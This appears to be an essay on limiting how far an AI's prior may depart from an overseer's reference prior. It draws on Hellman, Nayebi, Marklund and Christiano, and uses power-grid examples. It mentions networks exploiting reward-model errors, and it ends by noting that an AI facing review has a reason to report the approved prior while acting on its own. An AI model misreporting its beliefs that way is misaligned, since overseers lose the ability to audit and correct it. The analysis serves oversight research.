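In Marklund and colleagues' worked example, a small grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of about 7.0 or less is 0.1-catastrophic (η = 0.1). A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny η. An overseer could pick a small η and choose a radius within which no permitted prior leads to η-catastrophic performance. Marklund and colleagues do not apply their scale to priors, so this use is an inference.

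### Disagreement as a bet

Two people with different priors can each expect to profit from a bet against the other. *Almost Common Priors*, by Hellman, uses this to measure how far a group is from having a common prior. Each person's current beliefs may fit many priors, so Hellman chooses one fitting prior per person, and a single distribution, to make the total distance between the distribution and those priors as small as possible. Each distance is the sum of absolute differences in probability. The measure is the smallest total divided by the number of people. For two people, it equals the TV distance between the closest pair of fitting priors.

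The theorem concerns bets in which each person's best and worst payoffs are at most 2 apart. The distance exceeds δ exactly when there is such a bet that everyone expects to win by more than δ, whatever they have privately learned. If B and the overseer have no private information, their distance is 0.01, so they can't both expect to gain more than one cent on a bet whose payoffs vary by up to $2. Hellman notes that with a distance below one in a billion, a bet that gave everyone an expected gain of a few pennies might have to put billions of dollars at risk. A TV radius therefore also limits how much two parties could both expect to gain by betting on their disagreement.

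The measure is less suitable for auditing where an AI started. In one of Hellman's examples, two players begin with priors over eight states that are 0.19 apart in total variation. They then receive different information and end up with exactly the beliefs that a uniform prior would have produced. Their prior distance is now zero, although neither ever held the uniform prior. An auditor who found a distance of zero therefore could not conclude that the AI had started from the approved prior.

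Learning more can only reduce Hellman's distance. If everyone gives positive probability to every state that might be the true one, the group reaches a common prior after a limited number of steps in which somebody learns something new. The limit depends on the number of people, the number of states and what everyone knew at the start, but not on how far apart the priors were.

### What it costs to reach agreement

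Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, applies this result to people and AIs. There are N agents and M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and an objective that scores every state from 0 to 1. The agents agree if, with high probability, their expected scores differ by at most ε on every task. If δ is the permitted chance of failure, they can agree after at most

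constant × [M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)]

messages. The second term covers agents who already share a prior. It comes from earlier work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and doesn't contain D, so with a common prior the number of states makes no difference. The first term is the cost of reaching a common prior.

The agents take turns announcing their expected scores. As long as they disagree, some announcement must eventually surprise an agent, who can then rule out some states. Hellman's theorem limits how many times this can happen before their beliefs fit a common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue until they agree. Hellman's example shows that this prior need not be the approved reference, so the agents could agree without the AI returning to the reference.

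The theorem assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, honest messages that always arrive, and a finite list of states. Each agent must also know what the others could have learned, but need not know what they actually learned. Nayebi treats this as a best case because anything that takes too many resources under these assumptions will take even more in practice.

For one person, one AI and one task, with ε and δ both 0.1, the first term is 4D and the second is 1.28 million, ignoring constants, where D is the number of states. The first term, which comes from the lack of a common prior, hardly matters for the three power-grid hypotheses, but it is the larger term once there are more than about 320,000 states. A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10^30 possible sets of answers, each of which is a state.

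This bound does not include the size of the disagreement. Its first term is the same whether the priors are half a unit or a billionth of a unit apart, and it disappears only if they are identical. This doesn't prove that tiny differences require many messages, because an upper bound only gives a number of messages that is enough.

An AI that is close to the reference can avoid most of this burden by holding the whole conversation as if the reference were its own prior, then returning to its real prior at the end. By the earlier limit, the average TV between posteriors is then at most twice the prior TV. So if the prior TV is at most εδ/2, the AI and the overseer will end up within 2ε of each other with probability at least 1 − 2δ under the reference, however many states there are. With ε and δ at 0.1, the prior TV has to be at most 0.005. AI C qualifies because this guarantee, like TV, gives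 very little weight to disasters.

Nayebi's lower bounds give the minimum communication that some cases require. The general bound is M N² log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant, and contains neither D nor the distance between priors. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the first version of the work, proves it using agents who share a prior. The bound therefore shows how the required communication grows with the number of tasks and agents, but not how it depends on differences between priors.

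The 2026 version adds bounds in which the distance does appear. Nayebi's distance, ν, leaves out Hellman's division by the number of people, so for two agents with one prior each it is twice the TV. If the agents' posteriors must end up closer together than their priors were, by a set factor, the bound becomes

M N² [ν + log(1/ε)]

This changes little, because ν is at most 1 here. A stronger bound replaces ν with Dν, where D is the number of states. With a million states, Dν is 20,000 for B's distance of 0.02 but 1 for a distance of one in a million, so the size of the disagreement matters a great deal under this bound.

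The stronger bound covers a narrower set of conversations. It requires that each bit change the odds between states by only a limited factor, that what the agents know have a particular structure, and that they first build a common prior by a specific method. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi states the result for "well-behaved finite-bit Bayesian communication", a description that leaves out the last condition. An AI that borrows the reference prior for the conversation doesn't need to build a common prior.

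For agents with limited computing power, a small distance can require more computation than a large one. Nayebi considers agents who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, and shows that in some cases they need at least about 1/ν samples before they start talking. A difference of one in a million then takes around a million samples to find. The auditor has the same problem with a rare hypothesis. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety.

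Even when agents share a prior, the method is impractical if they have to pass as ideal Bayesians. With only two agents and very loose targets, the upper bound is still a number with about 19 trillion digits. According to the first version, models trained on human data may also start close to people's priors. If they do, ignoring the remaining disagreement would do little harm, while finding it would take a lot of work.

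### Judging the AI by the designer's uncertainty

An AI's own prior is a poor reference for judging its behaviour. Marklund and colleagues instead judge the agent by the uncertainty of the designer or some third party. They argue that treating the prior in a decision problem as the agent's beliefs, as many papers do, makes no sense when the aim is to find out whether the agent will cause a catastrophe. The designer chose the agent's prior as one component of the algorithm, so the prior is part of what needs evaluating.

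That uncertainty has two sources. The designer may not know some facts about the world, and may not have had time to write down what they do know or want. Marklund and colleagues call uncertainty from the second source specification uncertainty. They assume that people could in principle specify their preferences completely, but have to deploy systems long before doing so.

On this view, we can measure each AI's departure from the reference directly by letting the AI choose by its own prior, then using the reference prior to calculate how much value its choice loses. In the earlier power-grid example, the benefit of the change offsets 5 units of damage. The AI can decide at once, or first run the earlier test for disaster, which has a 1% false alarm rate.

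| Expected value lost, judged by the reference | AI A | AI B | AI C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides at once | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Runs the test first | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Without the test, B refuses a change that it would approve under the reference prior. With the test, B makes the same choices as it would under the reference prior, because a negative result rules out disaster and a positive one justifies refusing. C approves the change even after a positive result, when the expected damage under the reference prior is 10 units. C's loss is small only because positive results are rare. Which AI loses the most therefore depends on the available evidence, which isn't included in any distance between the priors.

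Marklund and colleagues also let the agent's behaviour depend on facts that the designer doesn't know. If the designer expects an AI to have picked up true information, the designer can judge an AI with a different prior to be better than one with the designer's own. A limit on the distance between priors doesn't account for this possibility.

### Building the reference from people's judgements

Designers rarely write down their uncertainty in a form that anyone could compare with an AI's prior. Christiano, whose preferred remedy is a better outer prior, has proposed building one with a method called learning the prior.

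People can't read all the data an AI learns from, so they can't say what they would believe after seeing it. Christiano's idea is to divide that judgement into pieces small enough for a person. A background model, Z, is a text that sets out facts, rules of logic, ways to extrapolate trends and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data. They also judge how probable each individual answer in the data would be if Z were true. The score of a background model is

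ln prior(Z) + Σ ln P(answer | question, Z)

which is the log of Bayes' rule without the evidence term. Neural networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a search finds the text with the highest score. People then answer new questions on the assumption that this text is true, and another network learns to imitate those answers.

Suppose people give a 90% probability to a text saying that faults on the grid are independent, and 10% to one saying that faults set off other faults. If the second text makes each recorded outcome 1.2 times as probable as the first does, it becomes the more probable text after 13 records. This conclusion follows from people's own starting judgements, even though nobody had to read all the records.

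This would give an overseer a readable reference, and the AI would use its learned judgements only on the kind of questions it was trained on. But the networks only approximate people's judgements, so a search for the highest-scoring text may find one that exploits the networks' errors, much as language models exploit reward models. Because only the best text is kept, the reference would leave out the chance of a rare disaster unless that text mentions it. Texts long enough to support superhuman predictions would also be too much for one person to judge without help from other AI systems. Even with that help, a network rewarded for generalising as people do might pursue some other goal.

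### When the AI is right and the overseer is wrong

The most serious objection to any tight limit is that it penalises an AI for being right where the overseer is wrong. Suppose B's prior, which gives disaster a probability of 0.0101, is correct. The change then brings a benefit of 5 units but causes 10.2 units of damage on average. An AI held to the reference approves it, for a net loss of 5.2 units, whereas B would have refused. If the reference is correct, B's refusal forgoes a net benefit of 4.8 units. Holding the AI to the reference is therefore worthwhile only if the overseer is at least 52% sure that the reference is better than B's prior.

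On ordinary questions, overseers can no longer assume that human experts forecast better than AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. Ten professional forecasters, scored as a team, led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead was about as small in spring 2026, down from 20 points a year earlier. A limit that forced the AI systems to match the professionals would probably not have improved the systems' forecasts, and it would have removed any advantage on questions where the systems were more accurate.

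The result is weaker evidence about priors. The forecasts were posteriors, made after gathering evidence, and the scores compare teams, so an individual system could still have strange beliefs. A tie also gives an overseer no reason to prefer the AI when the two disagree. Above all, the questions had answers within months. AI X had an excellent record on routine forecasts but failed on the one that mattered. A record that could vindicate B would have to cover many changes, because if B is right, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster. The results are a good argument against tightly limiting an AI's distance from the prior on questions that somebody can soon check, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

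One reply is that the overseer could broaden the reference, giving 90% of the weight to the original and 10% to B's view. The new reference gives disaster a probability of 0.0011, and B's KL(AI from reference) falls from 0.037 to 0.013 nats, which is within a limit of 0.02. If the two views are about how often such changes lead to disaster, a single disaster raises the weight on B's view from 10% to 92%. If the original view is right, the broader reference adds little log loss, at most 0.105 nats in total.

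Broadening the reference helps only with alternatives that somebody thought to include, and a very broad reference can give weight to hypotheses like AI X's. Broadening also changes what the overseer has approved, because expected damage under the new reference is 1.2 units instead of 0.2, and the overseer has to be willing to act on that figure too.

The other reply is to let a departure trigger a review instead of a correction. When the AI's prior goes beyond the radius, people look for the reason and change either the AI or the reference. If the overseer thinks B and the reference are equally likely to be right, the best choice without a review is to refuse the change, for a gain of zero. A review that settled the question would gain 2.4 units on average, so it would be worth doing if the effort, measured in the same units, came to less than that. A false alarm would then take up a reviewer's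 time instead of overriding a correct belief, so the overseer can set a tighter radius for reviews than for corrections.

During the review, the AI needs a default that is acceptable under both priors, such as postponing the change. In an emergency, there may be no such default. The reviewers also need evidence beyond the reference prior, or they will reject whatever disagrees with it. An AI that expects delays when it departs from the approved prior has a reason to report that prior while acting on its own prior.
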